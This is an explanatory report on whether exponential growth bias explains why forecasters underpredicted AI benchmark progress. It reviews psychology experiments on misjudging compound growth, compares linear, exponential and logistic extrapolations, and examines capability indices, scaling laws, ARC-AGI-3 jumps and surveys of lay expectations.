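# Does exponential growth bias explain why forecasters underpredict AI benchmark progress?

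## What exponential growth bias is and who says it explains AI surprises

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor per period, such as a debt at compound interest or an epidemic in its first weeks. Psychologists have documented the bias since the 1970s, with questions about pollution, savings, economic growth and disease. More recently, it has become a popular explanation for why experts and forecasting crowds have repeatedly expected slower progress in artificial intelligence than occurred since about 2020. In 2021, for example, forecasters greatly underestimated how many problems AI systems would solve a year later on MATH, a test of competition mathematics.

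A benchmark, such as MATH, is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, usually from 0 to 100%. The state of the art is the best score any system has reached by a given date. Forecasts of these scores come from researchers in the field, from superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions), and from forecasting crowds, groups whose separate estimates an organiser combines into one, often by taking the median. A forecast is an underprediction if the outcome lands above it, or far out in the upper tail of the range the forecaster gave.

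Forecasts can be too low for many reasons. This report examines the claim that AI forecasts were too low because people projected a compounding process as if it added the same amount each period. This error, called linearization, is the strict form of exponential growth bias.

### Who makes the claim

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim in the title of a 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The essay compares doubts about AI progress with complacency in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, which is what "again" refers to.

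*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls people's repeated underestimation of AI progress "an example of exponential blindness". The essay cites the length of task that an AI system can reliably complete, which the evaluation group METR tracks and which has doubled every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued in a preprint that this apparent exponential was really an S-curve about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that kept to the trend.

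This is an odd example of exponential growth bias, because the Pennsylvania researchers recognized that the growth was exponential and argued that it would slow. That may have been a bad forecast, but someone who understands compound growth could still make it.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a more careful version of this claim in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They hold that people tend to predict linear change where change is exponential, and that AI "may be another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". They report that on the forecasting website Metaculus, the median predicted date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. This shift is consistent with forecasters assuming linear progress and repeatedly having to correct their predictions, but also with their learning something new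 about how AI systems improve.

O'Neill and colleagues point mostly to quantities that grow exponentially. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, doubled every five to six months for leading models between 2010 and 2024. Benchmark scores differ because they cannot exceed 100%, so an error people make about exponential growth does not necessarily carry over to them.

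### The 1975 experiment

The psychology itself goes back to Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria, who in 1975 published what seems to be the first experiment on the subject. They showed people a short rising series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked for an intuitive continuation. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, print a series of this kind, an index for the years 1971 to 1975:

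3, 7, 20, 55, 148

Most people find it hard to believe that the index will be 22,026 in 1980. Each number is about 2.72 times the one before (the numbers are rounded powers of the constant e), and five more multiplications bring the index to that value.

Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects answered as if the growth factor were much smaller than it was. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the results with a parameter β, the share of the true exponent that a person takes into account. For most subjects β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. On the series above, a person with a β of 0.20 would multiply by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72. That gives about 400 for 1980, less than 2% of the correct figure. A β of 0.04 gives about 180.

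Linear thinking does not quite describe this. Someone who took the last step in the series, from 55 to 148, and added it five more times would reach 613. The typical answer to the number series was lower than a straight line through the last two points. (A second parameter, a general multiplier that varied a good deal between people, pushes some answers up. With a value of 1.1, which Timmers and Wagenaar call not unusual, the answer becomes about 650.)

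During the pandemic, scientists increasingly cited this experiment as proof that people cannot understand exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong: how flawed research may become self-fulfilling at last*, objects that the research was flawed. On Hamann's account, the experiment's conclusion may be right even though its design did not establish it.

One weakness of the task is that five numbers do not determine the next five. The answer 22,026 is correct only if the growth continues unchanged, so a subject who expects pollution or an epidemic to level off will write down a lower number without having misperceived anything. That expectation would be reasonable, because most or all of the processes that people call exponential eventually reach a limit, as Schonger and Sele (2021) remark in a footnote in *Intuition and exponential growth*.

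The case for the bias depends little on the 1975 experiment, because later experiments closed this gap and still found underestimation. Schonger and Sele told their subjects the growth rate, so each question had a single right answer. Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, asked a representative sample of Americans about compound interest, which doesn't level off, and paid them for accuracy. They estimated that 96% of the sample underestimated compound growth and that about a third neglected compounding altogether.

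### Two formal models, worked on one set of answers

Schonger and Sele ran their experiment online on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Nearly all of the 227 participants were students at Swiss universities. Schonger and Sele excluded students of mathematics, science and engineering, and the most common fields were law, medicine and architecture. Participants were asked to answer intuitively, without a calculator. In one question, they estimated how many people would be infected in 30 days in a country where 974 people are infected and the number grows by 26% a day.

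The answer is 999,253. The median subject wrote 15,000, and 90% of the group came in too low.

How biased an estimate of 15,000 is depends on the model used to measure the bias. If P is the starting value, r the growth rate and t the number of periods, the true value is P(1 + r)^t. Someone who treats the growth as completely linear believes it is P(1 + rt), which here is 974 × 8.8, or about 8,600. The median subject came a little closer to the true value.

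Schonger and Sele present Levy and Tasoff's model as a weighted mix of the two:

belief = α × P(1 + r)^t + (1 − α) × P(1 + rt)

An α of 1 means perfect accuracy and an α of 0 means complete linearization. In this formula, an answer of 15,000 implies an α of about 0.006, a weight of less than 1% on the true value. The α is so small because the true value is so large that even an α of 0.1 would give an answer above 100,000.

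Levy and Tasoff's own formula is slightly different, and the difference matters a lot for the number. They imagine a saver who puts a fraction α of the interest into an account that keeps compounding and stuffs the remainder under a mattress. With a constant rate the saver believes

belief = P × [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt]

Here the growth rate itself shrinks, and the same answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.31. Values of α from different studies are therefore directly comparable only if the studies used the same formula.

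Wagenaar and Sagaria's model leaves the exponential shape alone and shrinks the exponent. In its simplest version, with the general multiplier set to 1,

belief = P(1 + r)^(βt)

and 15,000 gives a β of about 0.39. This has a nice reading in days. The median subject gave roughly the right answer for day 12 when the question was about day 30.

A separate group answered the same question but was told that the number of infected people doubles every 3 days. That is the same growth rate to within rounding, yet this group's median answer was 256,000, which implies a β of about 0.80, or eight doublings instead of the correct ten. Both groups also answered a question about slower growth. The parameters below reproduce each median.

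| Growth as stated | True value after 30 days | Median answer | α in the plain mix | α in Levy and Tasoff's formula | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | above 1 | above 1 | 1.05 |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 0.006 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

None of the parameters is constant. The same group of people has a β of 0.63 for slow growth and 0.39 for fast growth, and when slow growth is expressed in doubling times, the median answer is slightly too high. So a β estimated from an epidemic question can't be used to calculate how far AI forecasts should fall short, although the models do describe the direction and rough shape of the error.

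Psychologists do not agree on that shape either. Levy and Tasoff object that a shrunken exponent implies an error after a single period, when nothing has compounded yet. With a β of 0.39, for example, a person would perceive 26% growth over one day as less than 10%. The model also cannot represent people who ignore compounding completely, who they estimate made up about a third of their sample. They argue that it also mispredicts people's errors about shrinking quantities. An asset that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years. Someone who ignores compounding expects 50%, while someone with a shrunken exponent expects more than 59%. Levy and Tasoff's subjects tended to guess too low.

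But Timmers and Wagenaar got a different result with falling series. They gave 35 Utrecht students sequences that shrank by a constant factor and asked for the value five years later. The students did far better than people do with rising series, and the best quarter of them answered correctly. Straight-line extrapolation cannot explain this. Timmers and Wagenaar also print a falling index for 1971 to 1975 with the values 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and a straight line through the last two drops below zero the next year. When the decline was steep, the median student guessed too high. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, defends a third view, that people fit a polynomial curve that bends upward more gently than an exponential. Timmers and Wagenaar thought their results with falling series were evidence against that too. At least for rising quantities, all these models predict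 that the typical answer will be too low.

### What weakens the bias

The simplest remedy is to state growth as a doubling time. This cut the share of people who answered too low from 90% to 67% in Schonger and Sele's fast-growth question, and from 65% to 41% in their slow-growth question, plausibly because people can more or less double a number ten times in their heads but can't raise 1.26 to the thirtieth power.

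A short warning also helps. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, told some participants that many people wrongly imagine the virus spreading at a steady pace, and that American cases were actually doubling every three days. Those participants' estimates of the week's case numbers then curved more strongly than a control group's. Because the warning both described the error and gave the doubling time, it is hard to tell which piece of information caused the difference.

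Plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic axis can help people extrapolate it, because equal distances on that axis stand for equal ratios and the growth appears as a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, had 521 people extrapolate scatterplots and found their linear extrapolations precise and largely unbiased. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, estimates were close to the truth with a logarithmic axis but well below it with an ordinary one. At 36% and above, the advantage mostly vanished, and estimates were still clearly worse only with an ordinary axis stretched to ten times the height of the data, which made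 the early growth look flat.

Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, found that a logarithmic chart helped Lithuanian students compare outbreaks but made it harder for them to read values. When students had to say which of two countries a third country's outbreak would come to resemble, 96% chose correctly with a logarithmic axis and 60% with a linear one, which is not much better than chance. When they had to read a value off the chart, 42% succeeded with the logarithmic axis and 86% with the linear one. When they had to predict a future number, they guessed too high from the logarithmic chart and too low from the linear one.

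More data does not seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in their 1978 paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. They argue that people underestimate the growth factor, then apply their estimate quite consistently.

The evidence on whether mathematical knowledge reduces the bias is mixed. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues tested equal numbers of computer science and foreign language students. The two groups performed equally well before a short lesson, but the computer science students improved more after it. In the earlier work that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues review, one experiment found no benefit from mathematical sophistication, while Ciccione and colleagues found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated less. Expertise in the subject at hand seems to make little or no difference.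 Levy and Tasoff likewise found no correlation between the bias and education.

Knowing about the bias is not enough to avoid it. Schonger and Sele asked their subjects how most other participants had done on the fast-growth question. In the growth-rate group, 83% said the others had answered too low, as did 91% in the doubling-time group. They were right, but most of them had also answered too low themselves.

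### Would a forecaster with a calculator make this mistake?

One reason to doubt this explanation is that most of these experiments forbid calculation, which is the first thing a forecaster would do. Timmers and Wagenaar gave their students 30 seconds per problem and told them not to apply formal rules. A superforecaster has days, a spreadsheet and a chart with a logarithmic axis, and can fit the growth factor by computer instead of guessing it. Anyone with a phone can calculate that 974 cases growing by 26% a day become 999,253 after 30 days.

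Respondents to Levy and Tasoff's online survey were paid and could use any tool or ask a friend, but the median α in the paper's formula was still only 0.53. Perhaps most respondents didn't use a calculator because they didn't think they needed one. In a separate laboratory experiment, the average mistake cost subjects $13.94, yet they would pay only $5.76 to see the correct answer.

*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) separates arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. Business students answered the same 14 questions about household finance twice, the second time with a pocket calculator. Errors that disappeared with the calculator were arithmetic, and the rest were conceptual, meaning that the student did not know what to calculate. The questions ranged from the future value of a single investment, where these students were expected to know the formula,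 to savings plans with many overlapping deposits, where most were not. The students overrated the accuracy of their unaided answers. They also wanted the calculator most when a question felt hard, which is often when a calculator helps little.

Professional forecasters presumably make few arithmetic errors, so if they share the bias, they share the conceptual part of it. The laboratory results on that part are less reassuring. Schonger and Sele also asked subjects how many infections a country would avoid if safety measures cut the daily growth of infections from 26% to 9%. The correct answer was about 986,000, and the median answer was 8,600. Subjects did worse than their own answers to the two simpler questions implied, because they overlooked the compounding when it was part of a larger problem.

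Questions about AI are nearly always of this embedded kind. A forecaster asked about next year's state of the art is given a handful of past scores but no growth rate, and has to infer what sort of process produced them, as with the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. A forecaster who assumes the process is linear will predict too low, however precisely they extend the line. A forecaster who fits the exponential correctly but then lowers the prediction because they expect a slowdown will also predict too low, even though they don't have exponential growth bias.

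## What each explanation predicts about forecasting errors

A benchmark score can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't go above 100%. A score of 1% that doubled every year would reach 100% in the seventh year, and a score of 7% in the fourth. So if exponential growth bias explains low forecasts of benchmark scores, it must affect how forecasters predict either the early stretch, while the score is still multiplying, or something underlying the score that has no ceiling, such as training compute, spending, or the length of task a system can complete.

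Forecasts can also be too low for reasons unrelated to compounding. Scores may follow an S-shaped curve that forecasters extend in a straight line. New methods may cause jumps that don't appear in past trends. Forecasters may stay too close to the last score they saw or to their sense of how hard the tasks are, which psychologists call anchoring. They may also not know the research on the gains from building larger models. All of these would make forecasts too low at least some of the time, so underprediction alone can't show which explanation is right, though the pattern of the errors might.

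### Three ways to extend the same two scores

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 1.7% to 7% in a year. Someone who extends this in a straight line adds 5.3 percentage points a year. Someone who extends it exponentially multiplies by about 4.1 a year. A forecaster could also use a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again towards a ceiling. To draw one, the forecaster converts each score p into log-odds:

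log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction inside the brackets is the number of solved tasks per unsolved task. A score of 7% means 7 solved tasks for every 93 unsolved, which gives log-odds of about −2.6. A score of 1.7% gives about −4.1, so the log-odds rose by about 1.5 in the year the score went from 1.7% to 7%. On a logistic curve the log-odds rise by the same amount each year, so the forecaster adds 1.5 for each year ahead and converts the result back into a percentage.

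| Years from now | Straight line | Logistic curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | 12% | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 18% | 60% | 119% |
| 3 | 23% | 87% | 489% |

The exponential forecast is decent for one year and absurd after two. It starts well because the odds and the score are almost equal when a system solves few tasks, and on a logistic curve the odds grow exponentially (here by a factor of about 4.5 a year). The score tracks the odds closely up to perhaps 20%, then falls behind because, unlike the odds, it has a ceiling.

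If the benchmark really follows the logistic curve, the straight line is 64 points too low by the third year. That looks like a textbook case of linearization. But the straight-line forecaster isn't always too low. Suppose they come back every year and extend the latest step by one more year:

| Last two scores | Straight-line forecast | Next score on the logistic curve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
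| 1.7%, 7% | 12% | 25% | 13 points too low |
| 7%, 25% | 43% | 60% | 17 points too low |
| 25%, 60% | 95% | 87% | 8 points too high |
| 60%, 87% | 100% (the line gives 114%) | 97% | 3 points too high |

One-step forecasts like these switch from too low to too high exactly when the latest score passes 50%, because the next gain is larger than the last one below that point and smaller above it.

This affects how to interpret past forecasts, because people usually write forecasting questions about hard new benchmarks with low scores, and rarely about nearly solved ones. Low scores fall in the half of the curve where a straight line undershoots. A tournament made up of such questions would show a lot of underprediction even if its forecasters had no trouble with compound growth and their only mistake was extrapolating in a straight line.

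Knowing the right shape doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In the example, a first score of 1.7% led to a forecast of 87% after three years. With the same method, a first score of 1% would have led to a forecast of 97%, and 2.5% to a forecast of 66%. On a 200-question test, 1% and 2.5% are only three right answers apart.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores on real benchmarks generally follow an S-curve, both over time and as computing power increases. They also warn that the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because most of the available scores lie on the flat part at the bottom of the curve, which makes it hard to tell when the steep part will begin.

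### Scaling laws and sudden scores

The S-curve describes how scores rise but not why. Scaling laws explain much of the rise. These are fitted formulas that relate a model's error in predicting the next piece of text to the model's size, training data and training compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that this error fell as a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and that some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In their fit, ten times as much compute, used efficiently, cut the error by about 11%. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised these findings in 2022, concluding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the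 same training compute.

Under these laws, fast growth in compute produces slow improvement. If training compute quadruples every year (a doubling time of six months), the model's prediction error falls by only about 7% a year under Kaplan's formula.

A benchmark score can still rise quickly while the error rate falls slowly. For example, a maths problem might take ten steps, with credit given only for the right final answer and any single mistake making that answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time solves about 3% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model improves gradually at each step, but anyone who sees only final answers sees years of very low scores followed by a rapid rise.

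Researchers call this pattern emergence. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many examples of tasks on which smaller models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that all-or-nothing grading produced much of the suddenness, and that the same models improved more smoothly when graders gave partial credit. This helps forecasters only a little when a question is scored on exact answers, because they need partial-credit data and a way to convert it into exact-answer scores.

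Growth bias can also affect a benchmark forecast through the forecaster's projection of training compute. In a simplified case, the whole yearly gain on the benchmark at 7% comes from training compute that quadruples each year, so each quadrupling adds 1.5 to the log-odds. A forecaster could understand the S-curve perfectly but project compute linearly. Over the past year, compute rose by three-quarters of today's level, so this forecaster adds that amount each year and expects 1.75, 2.5 and 3.25 times today's compute over the next three years. The actual multiples would be 4, 16 and 64.

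The logistic curve converts those compute forecasts into scores of 12%, 17% and 21%. The person who knew nothing about compute and drew a straight line through the scores predicted 12%, 18% and 23%. Nobody could tell from these forecasts alone which person had misunderstood compounding.

The explanations predict different errors later on the curve. Suppose the score has gone from 25% to 60%, and the true figure for the next year is 87%. A straight line through the scores gives 95%, which is too high, while a forecaster who linearizes compute predicts 73%, which is too low. Bias about the inputs pushes forecasts down at every point on the curve, so forecasts that are too high in the upper half of a benchmark are evidence against this form of the bias, at least as the main error. Forecasts that are too low in the lower half don't help much to identify the cause, because they are compatible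 with nearly every explanation.

### "Exponential" depends on the scale

People often ask whether AI progress is exponential as if the question had one answer. It depends on what one measures. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting 1,324 scores to a logistic formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability. The function σ converts log-odds into a percentage, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit used no dates or compute data. When Ho and colleagues then plotted the leading models' capability against time, it rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year.

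The research group Epoch AI maintains a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, a 2025 model. The index has no maximum. The best score rose from 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026, and Epoch AI's straight-line fit to this period has a slope of 14 points a year.

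Epoch AI's index is growing linearly, by 14 points a year, but the same progress is exponential when measured by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that match still holds, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or about a sevenfold increase in task length every year. Forecasters therefore make a large mistake about compounding if they extend task length in a straight line, but not if they extend the index that way.

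The index's scale depends partly on the logistic formula that relates capability to score. A different curve would stretch some parts of the index and squeeze others, and the line might bend. The formula is reasonable, but the straight line is an empirical finding that depends on it rather than a fact about intelligence.

The choice of scale also affects which curve fits best. In the preprint *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models and find that it matches them much better than an exponential does, with the steepest point already past in June 2025. But they measure error in units of task length, so the few newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the result. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new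 one. Ge and colleagues say that data alone can't rule out either shape, and they describe continued exponential improvement as plausible.

Their theoretical argument is more useful here than their fit. They model capability as the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. As one technology levels off, another takes over, so capability keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, extrapolating a smooth exponential trend already assumes that inventions will keep arriving.

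### When the slope itself changes

The most important recent invention of this kind was the reasoning model, which first appeared in September 2024 and is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Among models without this training, Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that slower trend to June 2026 would have predicted a best score of about 144, but the actual figure was 162. By the rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling, the forecast would have been too low by nearly four doublings in task length, even though the forecaster used the right scale and the right kind of line and had no bias about growth.

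Epoch AI tested for the break more formally. For Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, and judged each curve by how well it predicted later data. On three of the measures, the best description was a one-off jump with the arrival of reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times faster. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so a gradual speed-up remains possible. The fourth measure, based on a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Its rules allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, which may be why the new training helped less there. (The fourth measure also had only about a year of data from before the break, so the test might have missed one.)

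The trend may have changed again. Epoch AI's fitted line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range for the next record-setting model of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, the top of that range. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists it as one of the two models that lead the index. One high score doesn't establish a new slope, but it is another case where a straight line fitted on a sensible scale gave too low a forecast.

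### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 70% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 shows how little time an S-curve can take. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new skills, launched the benchmark in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best score by a leading AI system at launch was 0.50%.

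In the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, as The Decoder reported. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% by November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%.

In log-odds, the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is a gain of 5.8 in about six months. The invented benchmark above would take almost four years to gain that much. A forecaster who extended the scores from March (0.50%) and July (7.8%) to September would have predicted about 11% with a straight line and about 26% with a logistic curve, still less than half the actual score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model as a jump, a "noticeable step-function change".

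Some of the jumps came from the test setup. In July, OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, OpenAI, 2026). One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, and the other summarized old context instead of cutting it off. With a similar adapter, GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same effort level, and to 99.9% at its best. So a person who predicted in March that some model would reach 95% by September was either badly wrong or slightly too cautious, depending on which test setup the question counted. Forecasting records contain a fair number of questions like this, and the size of an error on one of them shouldn't count for much.

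The designers were surprised too. Before the launch, they expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games the systems solved. GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter, used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. The designers' expectation was a judgment about what machines find hard and did not involve extending a curve.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Growth bias should show up most clearly in quantities that have no ceiling. If a quantity doubles every year but a forecaster just adds last year's increase again each year, the outcome will be 1.3 times the forecast after one year, 2 times after two years and 3.2 times after three. If the quantity quadruples every year, those ratios are 2.3, 6.4 and about 20. The ratio of outcome to forecast should therefore rise with both the horizon and the growth rate, and be largest for quantities such as compute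 and revenue. Forecasters should also do better when they see growth stated as a doubling time, as subjects did in the laboratory.

That signature is less clear on benchmarks. The straight-line error in the first table widens for about four years and then shrinks, because the true score has stopped at 100% while the line keeps climbing. An error that grows with the horizon doesn't prove growth bias either, because anchoring can also produce one. A forecaster who anchors on the displayed 7% and allows for only half of the true change would predict 16%, 34% and 47%, with errors of 9, 27 and 40 points.

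A distinctive sign of anchoring is that forecasts move when the displayed score changes. An AI Digest survey on progress during 2025 offers a small example. It first showed respondents a top score of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and updated this to 72% some weeks later. Epoch AI notes that some of the lower forecasts seem to have started from the old figure. If forecasters instead anchored on difficulty, their forecasts would be lowest for the benchmarks that seem hardest to people, whatever the recent trend.

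If sudden jumps cause the errors, forecasts should be about right for a while and then miss badly on many benchmarks at once, with all the misses traceable to the same new method. Forecasts should not miss badly on benchmarks that the method doesn't help, and WeirdML V2 may be an example. This explanation becomes weaker if forecasts stay too low year after year, because forecasters who have seen several jumps can start to expect more. Jumps are also hard to identify, because scores arrive only when companies release models, often months apart, and a steep S-curve sampled twice looks just like a jump.

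If forecasters underpredict progress because they are unfamiliar with scaling, people who know the scaling results should do better than people who don't, on the same question and at the same date. Growth bias doesn't predict this, since subject expertise seems to do little to reduce the bias. But a good score for the informed group is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who study scaling tend to expect fast progress. In a period when nearly everything beat expectations, anyone who expected fast progress would have done well, even if their reasons were bad. The comparison is much stronger evidence if it includes some questions where progress was slower than expected.

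These patterns can occur together. A single forecaster could be anchored, be surprised by a new method and misjudge compound growth.

| Explanation | Errors it predicts | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Too low by a ratio that rises with horizon and growth rate; worst on compounding quantities such as compute and revenue | Anchoring, or a mistaken belief that growth will slow |
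| Saturation: an S-curve extended as a straight line | Too low while scores are below about 50%, too high above; no special error on quantities without a ceiling | In the lower half, growth bias gives almost the same numbers |
| Jumps from new methods | A few large misses, on many benchmarks at once, tied to a named method; otherwise small errors in both directions | A steep S-curve with few data points, or a change in test setup |
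| Anchoring | Forecasts cluster near the displayed score and move with it, or follow how hard the tasks seem | Growth bias, when the only evidence is that errors grow with horizon |
| Unfamiliarity with scaling results | Informed forecasters do better on the same question, and others catch up as they learn the results | General optimism about AI, in a period of fast progress |

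## Experiments on lay people's predictions of AI

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, reports six studies of how Americans judge the progress of AI. Meikle knew of no earlier research on exponential growth bias in technological progress. Participants earned 10 to 30 cents each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks.

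Meikle and Bonner (2024) followed this with a short paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting*, in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. According to the University of Kansas's announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024), they ran two experiments with several hundred Americans. They concluded that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that people reject unpleasant implications of fast progress even when they supplied the growth rate themselves. The announcement contains no effect sizes. The dissertation covers the same topic in detail, but its numbers may differ from the paper's.

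### What people think AI can already do

In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers or robots would be able to do each of 12 tasks, or had first done them. Machines had already done four of the tasks, by Meikle's reckoning, and the median participant placed all four in the future. An AI called Libratus had beaten professional poker players earlier that year, but the median answer for poker was 2020, and 7% of participants said it would never happen. The largest gap was for identifying types of cancer, which Meikle dates to 2016. The median answer was 2030, and 15% said never. (The cancer date is debatable. Meikle cites a television report on IBM's Watson, whose headline result was that Watson proposed the same treatments as doctors.)

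These people hadn't kept up with AI news, which is different from misjudging compound growth. Someone who has never heard of the poker program Libratus will give a future date for poker whether they think AI improves by equal steps or by doublings. Many were probably guessing, since every median answer that was a year was 2020, 2025, 2030 or 2050.

Forecasters can predict scores that are too low because they start from outdated ones. This error is closer to anchoring than to exponential growth bias, and an up-to-date list of scores would correct much of it.

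### Lay people expected faster progress than experts

Meikle also asked each of 388 people one of two questions that other researchers had asked AI experts. One was when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The other was when a computer would pass an hour-long Turing test, meaning that a human judge who exchanged typed messages with it couldn't tell it was a computer. Meikle expected lay people to give later dates than the experts.

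| Milestone | Group | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human jobs | Lay people | 2040 | 2055 |
| Most human jobs | Experts | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test | Lay people | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test | Experts | 2040 | 2075 |

The lay participants gave earlier dates than the experts on both questions. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, only 21 of them had answered the Turing test question, and Meikle couldn't test for significance without their individual answers. But a later survey is consistent with this result. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, reports that the median American adult expects human-level AI soon, although respondents decided for themselves what "human-level AI" meant.

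This result fits poorly with the growth-bias explanation. Americans do badly on compound interest, so if the same error shaped their expectations of AI, they should be among those who predict the slowest progress. Meikle suggests that experts may have given later dates because they know more about the obstacles, in which case they were anchoring on difficulty.

Expert opinion is also a poor substitute for the actual outcome when judging lay predictions. Meikle mentions a pilot survey in which 100 people gave a median date of 2055 for self-driving cars to cover 90% of American miles. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook, had told Meikle that it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. Meikle takes this gap as a sign that lay people will be surprised. But 2025 has passed with people still doing nearly all the driving, and the lay prediction may prove more accurate.

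### Underestimating a growth rate they were given

To measure growth bias itself, Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without a calculator, the balance of a $1 bank deposit after 20 and 40 years at a fixed annual rate of return. Each person saw one of six growth rates and the balance for the first few years.

When $1 grew at 10% a year, 61% of answers for its value in year 20 were too low, compared with 98% at 50% a year. The median error at 10% was $3.73, the same error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and answering $3.00 instead of $6.73. At 100% a year, the correct answer is $1,048,576 and the median error was about $1.03 million, so a typical low answer was around 2% of the correct amount.

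This is a clear demonstration of the bias, and it has nothing to do with AI. (Large numbers of this kind are slippery for everyone. In the University of Kansas announcement, Meikle says that a penny doubled 64 times comes to "more than 184 billion dollars". It comes to about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.)

### Motivated reasoning

People may also expect slow progress because they don't want fast progress. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) describe in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* as being more likely to arrive at the conclusions one wants to arrive at. Unlike exponential growth bias, this explanation implies that forecasts should be lowest for the outcomes people least want, however fast the underlying quantity grows.

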